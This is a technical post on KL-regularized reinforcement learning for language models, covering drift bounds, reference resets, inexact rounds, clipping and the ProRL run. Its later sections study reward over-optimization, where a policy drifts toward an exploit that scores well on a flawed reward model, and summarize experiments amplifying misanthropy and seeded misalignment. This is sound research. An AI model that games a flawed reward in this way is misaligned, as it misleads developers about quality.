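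We can make the steps as small as we like by mixing policies. The first step goes from R to a policy Q′ that samples from R 99.9% of the time and from Q 0.1% of the time. KL divergence is convex, so KL(Q′||R) is at most 0.1% of KL(Q||R). Since KL(Q||R) is 8.28 nats, that is 0.0083 nats. The second step goes from Q′ to a policy P′ that samples from Q′ 99.9% of the time and from P 0.1% of the time. Q′ gives every number at least a thousandth of its probability under Q, so KL(P||Q′) is at most 0.15 + log 1000, or 7.06 nats. KL(P′||Q′) is at most 0.1% of that, or 0.0071 nats.

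Both steps are below 0.01 nats, yet KL(P′||R) is infinite because P′ still gives P a small weight. Smaller mixing weights would shrink the steps further without making the total finite. So no function of the step sizes can bound the drift for all policies, even for two steps.

A language model with a cap on response length has finitely many possible responses, so its total drift is finite if the base policy gives each of them some probability, but it can still be very large. Consider a 1,000-token text whose tokens each have a log-probability of about −10 under the base policy, for a total of about −10,000. Raising the text's probability to one in a million requires a KL divergence of just under 0.01 nats. A second step of the same size can raise it to 0.15%. The total drift from the base policy is then about 15 nats, or 750 times the 0.02 nats obtained by adding the two per-step limits.

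Such a jump is unlikely in ordinary training because the optimizer would never sample the text. The example is more relevant to measuring drift, because nearly all the divergence comes from about one response in 670. An estimate from 500 sampled responses therefore has a 47% chance of including no such response and coming out close to zero.

The example also shows that drift doesn't translate directly into a change in behavior, since the policy has changed only 0.15% of its responses. Gao and colleagues similarly caution against comparing optimization methods by KL divergence alone, because some changes increase the divergence without affecting reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

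### Hard limits reach the maximizer in a fixed number of steps

A per-step budget sounds stricter than a penalty because the policy can't exceed it. Over many steps, it can be much less restrictive.

Suppose there are two responses, the better one has a base probability of 0.01, and each step maximizes expected reward subject to KL(new||old) ≤ 0.01. For small changes, moving the probability from p to p + Δp costs about

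(Δp)²/(2p(1 − p)).

The same Δp therefore produces a smaller KL divergence near p = 0.5 than near 0 or 1. Changing variables to φ = 2 arcsin(√p), which runs from 0 to π as p runs from 0 to 1, removes this dependence on p. The KL divergence of a small step is then about (Δφ)²/2, so a per-step limit of δ lets φ advance by √(2δ), or 0.141 for δ = 0.01.

The base probability of 0.01 corresponds to φ = 0.200, which leaves a length of 3.142 − 0.200 = 2.941 to p = 1. At 0.141 per step, this takes 20.8 steps, and solving the steps one at a time gives 21. The last step reaches the greedy maximizer exactly, because moving all the probability to the better response produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is within the per-step limit once p exceeds exp(−0.01), or 0.990.

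The per-step KL divergences add up to about 0.2 nats over the 21 steps, but the total drift is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. That is the most a policy can drift toward that response, reached when it puts all its probability there.

If the better response starts with a probability of one in a million, two steps raise it to about 1%, so the policy reaches the greedy maximizer after 23 steps instead of 21. The budget used rises only slightly, but the drift triples to 13.8 nats.

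A hard limit does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so the policy takes the same 21 steps whether the better response earns 1 more or a meaningless 0.001 more. With a fixed penalty of β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.001, the policy would need about 9,190 rounds to reach 99%. With a gap of 1, the β implied by the hard limit is about 3.5 when the two responses are equally likely, and it falls to zero in the last step.

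The order of the two policies in the KL limit also matters. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) compares TRPO, which limits KL(old||new), with mirror descent policy optimization, which penalizes KL(new||old). TRPO's order averages over responses from the old policy, so making a response that the old policy almost never gives more likely barely increases the KL.

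With δ = 0.01, one step under TRPO's limit on KL(old||new) can raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 1%. It can do the same for the 1,000-token text with a log-probability of −10,000, which produces a drift of about 99 nats. But the policy can never reach the greedy maximizer exactly under this limit, though it can get extremely close, because KL(old||new) is infinite if the new policy assigns zero probability to a response that the old one sometimes gives.

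### Limits that do hold

Several quantities do bound total drift. Some require exact rounds, while others hold for any sequence of policies.

For an exact chain with a fixed reward, the drift never exceeds log(1/p_0), where p_0 is the base policy's total probability of the highest-reward responses. This is the divergence of the limit policy. Comparing π_K with the limit policy on the equivalent single update gives a slightly stronger bound:

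KL(π_K||π_0) ≤ log(1/p_0) − K(r\* − J_K)/β,

where r\* is the highest reward. After ten rounds of the running example, the right-hand side is 6.91 − 2.00 = 4.91 nats, compared with an actual drift of 4.39. The bound doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, but it may be of little practical use. If the highest-scoring text is a strange string that the base policy would almost never write, log(1/p_0) could be hundreds of nats.

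The range of the rewards gives a bound that doesn't require p_0. If all rewards lie in an interval of length R, then

KL(π_K||π_0) ≤ K²R²/(8β²).

The bound follows from treating the number of rounds as a continuous variable t. The expected reward rises at a rate of Var_t(r)/β, where Var_t(r) is the variance of the reward under the policy at t. The drift rises at t/β times that rate, or t Var_t(r)/β². Since the reward lies in an interval of length R, its variance is at most R²/4, so the drift rises at a rate of at most t R²/(4β²). Integrating this from 0 to K gives the bound, K²R²/(8β²).

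With rewards between 0 and 1, ten rounds cause at most 12.5 nats of drift at β = 1 and at most 0.125 nats at β = 10. This bound also explains why drift could be infinite in the integer example, since an exact round could produce those steps only with unbounded rewards.

Unlike per-step KL limits, limits on each step's maximum log-ratio add up to a limit on total drift. Let M_k be the largest value of log(π_k/π_{k−1}) over all responses. For any response, log(π_K/π_0) is the sum of the log-ratios from the individual steps, so it is at most M_1 + … + M_K. The drift is the average of log(π_K/π_0), so it can't exceed that sum either. This holds even if the rounds are inexact or the reward changes.

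For the running example, the bounds compare as follows, in nats:

| Rounds K | Actual drift | K²R²/(8β²) | Sum of maximum log-ratios | log(1/p_0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.34 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 2.50 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 7.03 | 4.64 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 28.13 | 6.40 | 6.91 |

The range bound is tightest for the first two rounds, but it keeps growing after the drift starts to level off. By round 5, the sum of the maximum log-ratios is the tightest of the three.

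We can't measure a maximum over all possible texts for a language model, so in practice a limit on it has to come from theory. Huang and colleagues prove such a limit for a version of PPO without clipping, in a simplified setting where the policy and the reward are both linear in fixed features. Within a round, no response's log-ratio to the reference exceeds 8B/β, where B depends on the size of the features and the reward weights. They set β = B, which allows up to 8 nats per round. This is a weak limit on total drift, since it allows 80 nats after ten rounds.

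PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio outside the clipping range, but updates for other samples can still move it outside. Even a strict cap of 1.2 on each token's ratio would allow a sequence's log-ratio to reach 182 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses, so it can't exceed 1. Unlike KL, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the total change is at most the sum of the changes at each step. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(KL/2). A step of 0.01 nats therefore changes the probability of any set of responses by at most 7.1 percentage points, and five such steps can raise it by at most about 35 percentage points above its value under the base policy.

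This guarantee applies to any sequence of policies, but it is uninformative after 14 steps. The bound is 0.99 at step 14 and exceeds 1 at step 15, and total variation can never exceed 1. The bound isn't very loose, since 15 steps in the hard-limit example raise the probability of the better response from 1% to about 83%. Bounding total variation also doesn't bound KL divergence. In the integer example, the first and last policies differ by at most 0.002 in total variation, but the KL divergence between them is infinite.

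## Correcting for updates that are only approximately solved

Dividing β by the number of rounds, K, gives the effective coefficient only if every round reaches its optimum. In practice, each round stops after a set number of gradient steps, uses a finite sample of responses, and updates network parameters that affect many responses at once. Some of these limitations only make the policy move less in each round, so the effective coefficient is larger than β/K. Others change which responses gain probability, and then no single coefficient describes the result.

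### Rounds that stop early

An exact round adds r/β to the log-probability of every response, up to a constant. We call the multiplier of r the tilt, so an exact round has a tilt of 1/β. The effective coefficient of a chain of rounds is one divided by its total tilt.

How much tilt does an unfinished round add? Suppose the optimizer takes m inner steps while the reference stays fixed. Each step moves from the current inner policy ρ_j to the policy that maximizes

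E[r] − β KL(π||π_ref) − (1/s) KL(π||ρ_j).

The first two terms are the round's objective. The last is a "proximal" penalty that keeps the step short, and s is the step size. The solution satisfies

(β + 1/s) log ρ_{j+1} = r + β log π_ref + (1/s) log ρ_j + constant.

The round starts at the reference, with a tilt of zero. If ρ_j has tilt a_j, then log ρ_j equals log π_ref + a_j r plus a constant, and substituting this gives

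a_{j+1} = (s + a_j)/(1 + sβ).

Subtracting both sides from 1/β shows what each step achieves:

1/β − a_{j+1} = (1/β − a_j)/(1 + sβ).

So every step divides the remaining distance to the full tilt by 1 + sβ, and after m steps

a_m = (1/β) × [1 − (1 + sβ)^(−m)].

With β = 0.1, s = 1 and m = 4, the bracket is 0.317, so the round adds a tilt of 3.2 instead of 10. The table shows four steps of size 1 at other values of β.

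| β | Tilt of a finished round | Tilt after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.90 |
| toward zero | unlimited | 4 |

When β is small, the tilt is close to m × s and barely depends on β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the tilt here by less than a quarter, although under β/K it would make the regularization ten times weaker.

The effective coefficient for a whole chain is the reciprocal of the sum of its rounds' tilts. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 with four steps each have a total tilt of 31.7, so the effective coefficient is 0.032, compared with β/K = 0.01 if each round were solved exactly. Later rounds don't make up for an earlier round's shortfall, because each round starts from a new reference.

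For a given number of steps, more frequent resets leave less regularization. Forty steps of size 1 at β = 0.1 produce a tilt of 9.8 in a single round, 31.7 in ten rounds of four steps, and 36.4 in forty rounds of one step. With no penalty, the same forty steps would produce a tilt of 40.

Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps in the inner loop, and they recommend solving the inner problem more fully. But m counts the steps between resets of the KL reference, which may be far more than the steps taken on one batch. If a run keeps its reference for 500 steps of this size, each round nearly converges.

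Stale data can also reduce the effective number of rounds. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the policy that generated the responses as the reference, and in asynchronous training that policy may be several updates old. If the reference is always k updates old and every update is exact, each update adds 1/β to the tilt of the policy from k updates earlier. The tilt therefore takes k + 1 updates to grow by 1/β, rather than one.

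This formula is hard to use mainly because no configuration file contains s. The learning rate sets the size of a change in parameters, and the resulting change in log-probabilities depends on the network. The closest match among standard methods is the natural policy gradient, which would give a tilt of 3.4 in the four-step example. An ordinary policy gradient changes common responses faster than rare ones, so stopping it early gives a policy that no value of the tilt can reproduce.

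### How much error a chain can tolerate

Huang and colleagues prove that a chain keeps almost the same guarantee as an exact one if each round ends close enough to its target. Let C be the average over prompts of 1/p_0, where p_0 is the base policy's probability of giving an optimal response. The KL divergence from each round's result to its exact target must be at most

1/(64 C K² log(eK)) nats.

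The reward gap after K rounds is then at most β log(2C)/K, compared with β log C/K for exact rounds. On most prompts, every policy in the chain also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base policy does. ("Most" means at least 75% of prompts for K = 20, and the share rises slowly with K.)

For C = 1,000 and K = 20, the permitted error is about 10⁻⁸ nats per round. For comparison, the first round of the running example at β = 1 moves the policy by 0.07 nats.

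The tolerance is so small because a tiny KL error can remove a rare response. After one exact round of the running example, C has probability 0.0038. A policy that never produced C but otherwise matched this target would be only 0.0038 nats from it. Later rounds could not bring C back, and the chain would converge to B.

Smaller errors do the same damage gradually. Lowering a response's probability p by a small fraction x produces an error of about p x²/2 nats. A 3.4% cut in each of 20 rounds halves C's probability relative to the exact chain. While C is at 0.001, each cut produces an error of only 6 × 10⁻⁷ nats. This is why the tolerance must be smaller when optimal responses are rarer or chains are longer.

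The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it has to cover errors that always fall on the best responses, and many errors don't. If each round in the running example stops after four steps at β = 0.1, the first round's KL error is about 2.3 nats, more than 200 million times the tolerance. The chain still converges to the greedy maximizer, and its reward gap satisfies the exact bound with 1/β replaced by 3.17. So a run that violates the condition may still converge, and we can't tell whether it will from the size of the KL error alone.

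The error theorem applies to any sequence of policies with positive probabilities. The full guarantees of Huang and colleagues, which also cover how many samples and gradient steps a method needs, assume a simplified setting in which the policy and the reward are both linear in fixed features. This corresponds to training only a last layer on top of a frozen network, but developers usually train the features too.

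Even in that setting, the number of sampled responses per round grows like the number of features divided by the permitted error, so an error of 10⁻⁸ nats requires at least hundreds of millions of responses. The guarantees show which methods avoid exponential scaling, but they don't provide a way to choose a batch size.

For methods that fit log-ratios to rewards by regression, Huang and colleagues give a condition on the squared error instead. After subtracting the average from each, β log(π_{k+1}/π_k) must match the reward with a mean squared error of at most

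β² / (4K² [C log(eK) + exp(S/β)]),

where S is the largest mismatch on any response. With C = 1,000, K = 20, β = 1 and a negligible S, the typical mismatch must be below 0.0004 units of reward. The samples reveal the average error but not S, which includes responses that nobody has sampled. A single response with a mismatch of 10 would make the tolerance more than six times stricter.

### When responses share parameters

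A network that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. It may therefore be unable to represent the target exactly, in which case the training loss determines which approximation it learns. Zhang points out that maximizing the regularized reward minimizes KL(π||target), while regression minimizes the squared error in the log-ratio, averaged over the sampling policy. The two methods have the same solution when the network can represent the target, but otherwise their solutions can differ.

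The difference can be large. Suppose the network in the running example has one adjustable parameter θ, which adds 0, θ and 2θ to the log-probabilities of A, B and C before rescaling. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5, so no θ fits them all. For one round at β = 0.1, the exact target gives C a probability of 60%. Maximizing the regularized reward yields θ = 5.4, which gives C 69%. Regression on responses from the base policy yields θ = 9.9, which gives C 99.5%.

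The base policy produces C once in a thousand tries, so the regression mostly fits the gap between A and B. The network extrapolates to C and adds 19.8 to C's log-probability, where the exact update would add 15. The regularized objective corrects most of this error because it averages over the new policy, which often produces C. The regression changes the odds between B and C as much as an exact round with β = 0.05 would. Parameter sharing can therefore leave a run with less regularization than β/K, even though unfinished rounds leave it with more.

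### The mean-reward baseline in Kimi's loss

The regression used for the Kimi models has a different target from an exact round, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. It minimizes the average, over responses from the current policy π_k, of

(β log(π/π_k) − r + r̄)²,

where r̄, the average reward under π_k, stands in for the exact normalizing term, β log Z.

Huang and colleagues split this loss into two parts. An average of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The variance is zero at the exact target. The mean is −β KL(π_k||π), because r − r̄ averages to zero, so the second part is

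β² KL(π_k||π)².

This is an extra pull toward the current policy. The resulting error in the fit has a bound proportional to 1/β⁴, so it shrinks quickly as β rises.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) find the exact minimizer in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. It solves a round with two penalties, the usual β KL(π||π_k) and a multiple of the χ² divergence, which is the average under π_k of (π/π_k − 1)². The second penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. Its weight depends on the rewards, and with rewards of 0 or 1 that weight doesn't vanish as β falls toward zero.

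We can see how much this slows a round by solving their equation numerically for β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1. An exact KL round would add a tilt of 10 in every row.

| Success rate before | After an exact KL round | After a Kimi round | Tilt of the Kimi round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% | 5.7 |
| 95% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 9.6 |

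A Kimi round changes the policy less than the exact update would when the model rarely succeeds, and by nearly the same amount when it almost always succeeds. Starting from a 1% success rate, three rounds give a total tilt of about 17 instead of 30, so the effective coefficient is 0.058 instead of 0.033. This coefficient also differs between prompts.

With more than two reward levels, the mean-reward baseline also makes the log-ratio nonlinear in the reward. Xu and colleagues show that the highest-reward responses gain less than under an exact KL round, and the lowest-reward ones lose less.

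The mean baseline is more practical because Z is hard to estimate from a few responses. Suppose the success rate is 1%, β is 0.1, and the optimizer draws 16 responses. The true log Z is 5.4. In 85% of such groups, no response is correct and the estimate of log Z is 0. With one correct response, the estimate is 7.2. The true mean reward divided by β is 0.1, and its estimates in the same two cases are 0 and 0.6.

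In experiments on mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues found that the version with an estimated normalizer was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much larger β. The mean-reward version trained stably with 16 small updates per batch. On two sets of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6% when trained with the mean-reward version and 13.8% with GRPO.

These experiments also show that β can be a poor guide to the speed of training. The rewards were +1 and −1, and one of the best runs used β = 0.005, so an exact KL round would multiply the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by exp(400). Even with Kimi's extra penalty, a fully solved round would almost eliminate wrong answers on a problem that the model solved 10% of the time. The 7B runs lasted 495 rounds, so the 16 updates per round, not β, must have determined the speed of training.

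### Clipping

PPO's clipping makes it even harder to tell how far the policy has moved in a round, because clipping doesn't penalize the policy once it is outside the permitted range.

In the two-response example, A has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, and B has a reward of 0. PPO uses rewards relative to the average, which are 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. If probability ratios are clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, the objective rises until A's probability reaches 0.36 and is flat after that. A policy with A at 0.36 has moved by 0.07 nats and one that always answers A has moved by 1.61 nats, but both maximize the objective.

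In practice, the gradient vanishes once every ratio is outside the band, so the policy usually stops moving soon after. How far it overshoots depends on the step size, the optimizer's momentum and the updates for other responses. The objective itself doesn't keep consecutive policies close.

Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping complements KL regularization but does not provide the same control on its own. In their analysis, the KL penalty determines the round's target, while clipping limits how many samples the optimizer needs when some ratios become large. Zhang adds that clipping biases the update.

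To prevent clipping from changing the target, Huang and colleagues let the ratios range from exp(−2R/β) to exp(2R/β), where R is the largest absolute reward. With β = R, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. An upper limit of 1.2 would match this formula only if β were about 11R. These are ratios for whole responses, whereas PPO implementations usually clip each token's ratio separately. Clipping to a narrow range with a small β therefore doesn't solve the KL-regularized problem, and 1/β is a poor estimate of how much tilt each round adds.

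### Estimating the effective coefficient from a finished run

We can measure the tilt directly if we still have the base model. For an exact chain with a fixed reward,

log(π_K(y)/π_0(y)) = r(y)/β_eff + a constant for the prompt.

The log-ratios for one prompt are linear in reward, with slope 1/β_eff. In the running example, after five rounds at β = 1, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 and log-ratios of −2.86, 2.14 and 4.64, so the slope is 5 and β_eff is 0.2.

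For a real run, the check has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of many prompts, some from the base model and some from the final one.
2. Score them with the reward that training used.
3. Compute the log-probability of each complete response under both models, adding up the tokens without dividing by length.
4. Within each prompt, subtract the average log-ratio and the average reward, then fit one line through all the points.

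The subtraction in the last step is necessary because the constant differs between prompts. Suppose the true slope is 5 and there are two prompts. The base model answers one correctly half the time and the other once in a thousand tries. Fitting a single line to the final policy's responses to both prompts gives a slope of 1.3, which would make the run seem to have almost four times as much regularization left as it really does.

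Noise in the scores also flattens the line. If half of the variation in measured rewards within a prompt is unrelated to the reward used in training, the estimated slope is half the true slope. A new reward model is therefore a poor substitute for the one used in training. If the reward changed between rounds, the horizontal axis should be the average of the rewards, weighted by each round's tilt.

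Some prompts provide no information because all their responses earn the same reward. This becomes common late in a run, when the final policy nearly always succeeds. Adding responses from the base policy restores the variation in reward. For an exact chain, the slope is the same whichever policy the responses come from, so comparing the slopes from the two policies tests whether the chain is exact. In the one-parameter example above, the slope is about 10 on samples from the base policy and about 20 on samples from the trained one. When the two estimates disagree like this, the run has no single effective coefficient.

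Curvature is another warning sign, so it's worth plotting the points before trusting the slope. For example, Kimi's loss should make the line flatter at high rewards.

A small slope doesn't prove the policy has stayed near the base. Training may have changed its style or vocabulary in ways that don't affect the reward. These changes scatter the points around the line and add to the total drift. Conversely, if longer answers earn more reward and training also lengthened answers for another reason, the slope will include both effects.

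Both log-probabilities should come from the same software. Zhang notes that the engine that generates responses and the one that trains the model can assign different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. Even a tiny consistent difference per token adds up over a long response.

### An experiment on continued and restarted training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model repeatedly on its own outputs strengthens its existing tendencies. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, then ran several cycles of further training.

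Their DPO experiments come closest to a chained update. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four of the traits: superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), misanthropy, and misalignment, which was seeded with risky financial advice. In each cycle after the first, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. They tested β values of 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. Another language model scored the trait from 1 to 100.

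In one version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference. The lucky and bliss traits grew over the cycles and in some runs reached an extreme level. Misanthropy increased moderately, and misalignment hardly increased. In the other version, each cycle restarted from the initial model and used that as the reference. The lucky and misanthropy scores did not increase significantly, except in one run of the lucky trait with a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset, where the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

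The restarts are informative because exact training would have amplified the traits in them too. If DPO fitted these pairs perfectly, the new policy's log-ratio to its reference would be log(π_latest/π_0)/β, where π_latest is the model that wrote the preferred responses. With π_0 as the reference and β = 0.1, each restart would multiply the previous log-ratio to π_0 by ten. Over the range of β, the factor would be between 2.5 and 40.

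Nothing like this happened, most likely because the cycles ended long before DPO reached its optimum. With two pairs per batch and one pass through the data, each cycle had only 20 to 80 gradient steps. A model restarted each cycle gets only that many steps of training, while a continued model builds on the progress from every earlier cycle.

β and the amount of data made a difference in the direction we would expect. Three lucky runs lost much of their coherence, and they combined a β of 0.025 or 0.05 with 120 or 160 pairs per cycle. In the other amplifying runs, the variety of plausible next words increased along with the trait. In the three incoherent runs, it later fell sharply. The running example has a similar pattern, since its probabilities become more even while B overtakes A and then concentrate on C.

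Continuing training from the last model isn't enough to amplify a trait. When Roe and colleagues continually trained one model to imitate its own documents, they found no significant amplification. This is expected, because training a model on its own samples doesn't change it on average. But training on the preference pairs pushed the model away from the initial one in every cycle.

These experiments support the idea that small updates accumulate when they share a direction, but they don't test the β/K formula. Roe and colleagues generated new preference data in each cycle, so there was no fixed reward, and the trait score doesn't measure the tilt or the total drift. They used small datasets and single-turn prompts, and scored each trait on only 12 questions.

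The experiments also can't show how much of the growth came from resetting the reference, because restarting replaces both the reference and the starting weights. Measuring this would require a third version that continues from the latest weights but keeps the initial model as the reference.

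## Deciding how many resets to allow

If each update is solved exactly, K rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as one update from the base policy with coefficient β/K. Choosing the number of rounds therefore also sets the strength of regularization. For example, going from ten rounds to twenty at β = 1 halves the effective coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05, even though β stays the same.

This also reduces the compute needed to compare strengths of regularization. Normally a developer would train one model for each value of β. Saving a checkpoint after every round of a chain gives a series of strengths in one run, and a last round with a different β can give a strength between those of two checkpoints. For example, two rounds at β = 1 followed by one at β = 2 give an effective coefficient of 0.4.

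If the rounds stop before convergence, the total tilt replaces K/β and has to be calculated from measured log-ratios. Either way, how much total tilt to allow depends mostly on whether the highest-reward responses are really the best ones.

### When the reward is reliable

If the reward measures exactly what the developers want, the greedy maximizer is the goal, and any regularization left at the end costs reward.

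Suppose a mechanical check gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. Each exact round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), as *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. One round is then enough for a problem that the base policy solves 1% of the time. For a problem it solves once in a million tries, one round raises the success rate to only 2.2%, and a second round after a reset raises it to 99.8%.

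One update with a fixed reference can't make a correct answer common if its base probability is far below exp(−1/β). Always giving the one-in-a-million answer, for example, would require a divergence of 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1. Li, Yan and colleagues make a similar argument for resetting the reference during a curriculum. In later stages, the preferred response may have almost no probability under the original model, and the divergence needed to produce it becomes arbitrarily large.

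A developer could avoid this without any resets by choosing a smaller β at the start. Huang and colleagues object that ordinary policy gradient training may then take far too long. For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt where the base policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Policy gradient training still needs a number of steps that grows like exp(c/√ε), for some constant c, to get within ε of the highest reward and stay there. Dividing ε by four doubles the exponent. The result holds with exact gradients, with any penalty for moving away from the base policy or none, and for any learning rate up to 1/5.

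Without resets, the penalty toward the base policy doesn't help because it has to be weak. For the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty coefficient β must be roughly proportional to ε. A penalty that weak starts to raise the best response's probability only after that probability has become exponentially small. With resets, β can be about as large as the rewards, which keeps every round easy to solve.

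In the example with 102 responses, resetting every 100 steps beat the fixed reference, and resetting every 10 steps reached the same reward after 520 steps. This last run was the fastest, even though it took 52 rounds and exact rounds would have needed only 30. It ended each round before the policy reached that round's optimum, so it spent fewer steps on the end of the round, when the policy is already close to the optimum.

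Huang and colleagues expect the same collapse in realistic training, but their worst-case proof doesn't show how often it happens in language models.

Their argument also doesn't require continuing until the regularization is gone. A developer can stop the chain of resets at any effective coefficient, so the decision to use resets is separate from the decision about how much total regularization to keep.

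Best-of-n sampling provides one possible stopping point. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* proves that, under certain conditions, a single response from the final policy can earn nearly as much reward on average as the best of n responses from the initial policy. The conditions include a large enough β and small changes to each token's probability within a round. If the initial policy is correct 1% of the time, the best of 64 responses is correct 47% of the time, and an exact chain with β = 1 passes that level in round 5. A developer satisfied with best-of-64 performance could therefore stop after round 5.

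Some people in online debates about KL penalties defend the greedy maximizer. They argue that a model should give the answer that looks best based on its information, and that this answer usually isn't random. A zero-entropy policy, which always gives the same response to a prompt, would then often be the right goal. Developers who want ten different attempts can reward variety directly, for instance by asking for a solution that works given that the earlier attempts failed. On this view, a KL penalty is mainly useful during training, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

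The usual reply is that no reward will ever be that good. Human text already reflects much of what people want, so if the policy stays near it, the reward only has to be accurate for similar text. The disagreement is mostly about how good feedback on difficult tasks can become. If it can become very good, the remaining regularization limits how much the policy can improve. Otherwise, the regularization protects against errors in the reward.

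### Resets in a long training run

ProRL is a well-documented case of developers deliberately resetting the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long run at NVIDIA that used this approach. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a modified GRPO on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following, using rewards that a program can check.

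They kept a KL penalty because GRPO without one quickly lost variety in its outputs. To keep the penalty from dominating the loss, they relied on a "hard reset", which replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and also clears the optimizer's stored state. They used it mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The training had eight stages:

| Run | Main change | What happened |
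|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, 8,000-token context | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains leveled off |
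| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and response length rose again |
| 8 | 16,000-token context, back to 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

Liu and colleagues report average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction-following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put even easy answers in the wrong format.

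It is hard to tell how much of this came from resetting the reference. When Liu and colleagues simply extended run 1, its scores on a coding benchmark dropped sharply, while training after a hard reset kept improving. But the hard reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and most of the later runs changed the data, the reward or the sampling as well. Separating the effects would require one run that resets only the reference and another that resets only the optimizer.

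The formula β/K is not useful for this run. The run used a β of 0.0001, so training a round to convergence would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(10,000), even before GRPO rescales the rewards. No round can have come close to that, so the small number of gradient steps must be most of what limited how far the policy moved.

The estimator may explain how such a small penalty could dominate the loss. It scores each sampled token by π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, which grows roughly in proportion to π_ref/π when that ratio is large. If a token is 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, it adds about 1 to the loss even after multiplication by 0.0001, as much as a typical normalized advantage. A few such tokens could have a large effect, which a reset would remove by making every ratio equal to 1.

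A reset removes the penalty just when the policy has moved far from its reference. This is reasonable if the reward checks correctness and the validation set tests the same skills. But with a learned reward model, falling validation scores during training are a typical sign that the policy is exploiting the model's errors, so a reset at that point would remove the penalty when it is most needed.

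### When the highest reward goes to a bad response

In the running example, A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. Now suppose C is an exploit, a response that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. Its true value is −1, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The proxy is right about A and B and wrong only about the rarest response. With β = 1 and exact rounds, the chain gives:

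| Rounds K | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | Correlation of proxy and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 1.30 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 20 | 1.50 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

For the first two rounds, the proxy reward and the true value are almost equal. The true value peaks around round 4 and then falls, and by round 9 the policy is worse than the base policy. The proxy reward rises the whole time, so plotting it would not reveal the decline.

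Other researchers have found the same pattern in experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimizing against a fixed reward model nearly always raises the score that model gives, while true quality improves at first and then often declines. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

The last column of the table shows when to stop. Let t be the total tilt, so that π_t is proportional to π_0 exp(t r), and let v(y) be the true value of response y. As t increases, the probability of y changes at the rate π_t(y)(r(y) − E_t[r]), where E_t is the average under π_t. Multiplying by v(y) and adding up over all responses gives the rate of change of the expected true value:

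E_t[r v] − E_t[r] E_t[v].

This is the covariance of the proxy reward and the true value under the current policy. Another small round therefore helps if the two tend to rise together across the policy's current responses, and hurts if they tend to move in opposite directions. In the example, the covariance reaches zero between rounds 4 and 5, at an effective coefficient of about 0.22.

A developer can estimate this covariance during training by drawing several responses to each prompt from the latest policy, having people judge them, computing the covariance within each prompt, and averaging over prompts. The responses must come from the latest policy. Under the base policy the correlation is 0.97, so this reward model would pass almost any accuracy test on base responses, even though fully optimizing it leads to the worst response available.

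The estimate can still miss a rare exploit. After two rounds, C has a probability of 1.2%, so a sample of 100 responses to this prompt has a 29% chance of missing it. The estimate becomes more reliable as the exploit becomes more common, so the warning tends to come around the peak rather than long before it.

### Over-optimization when the reward model is retrained

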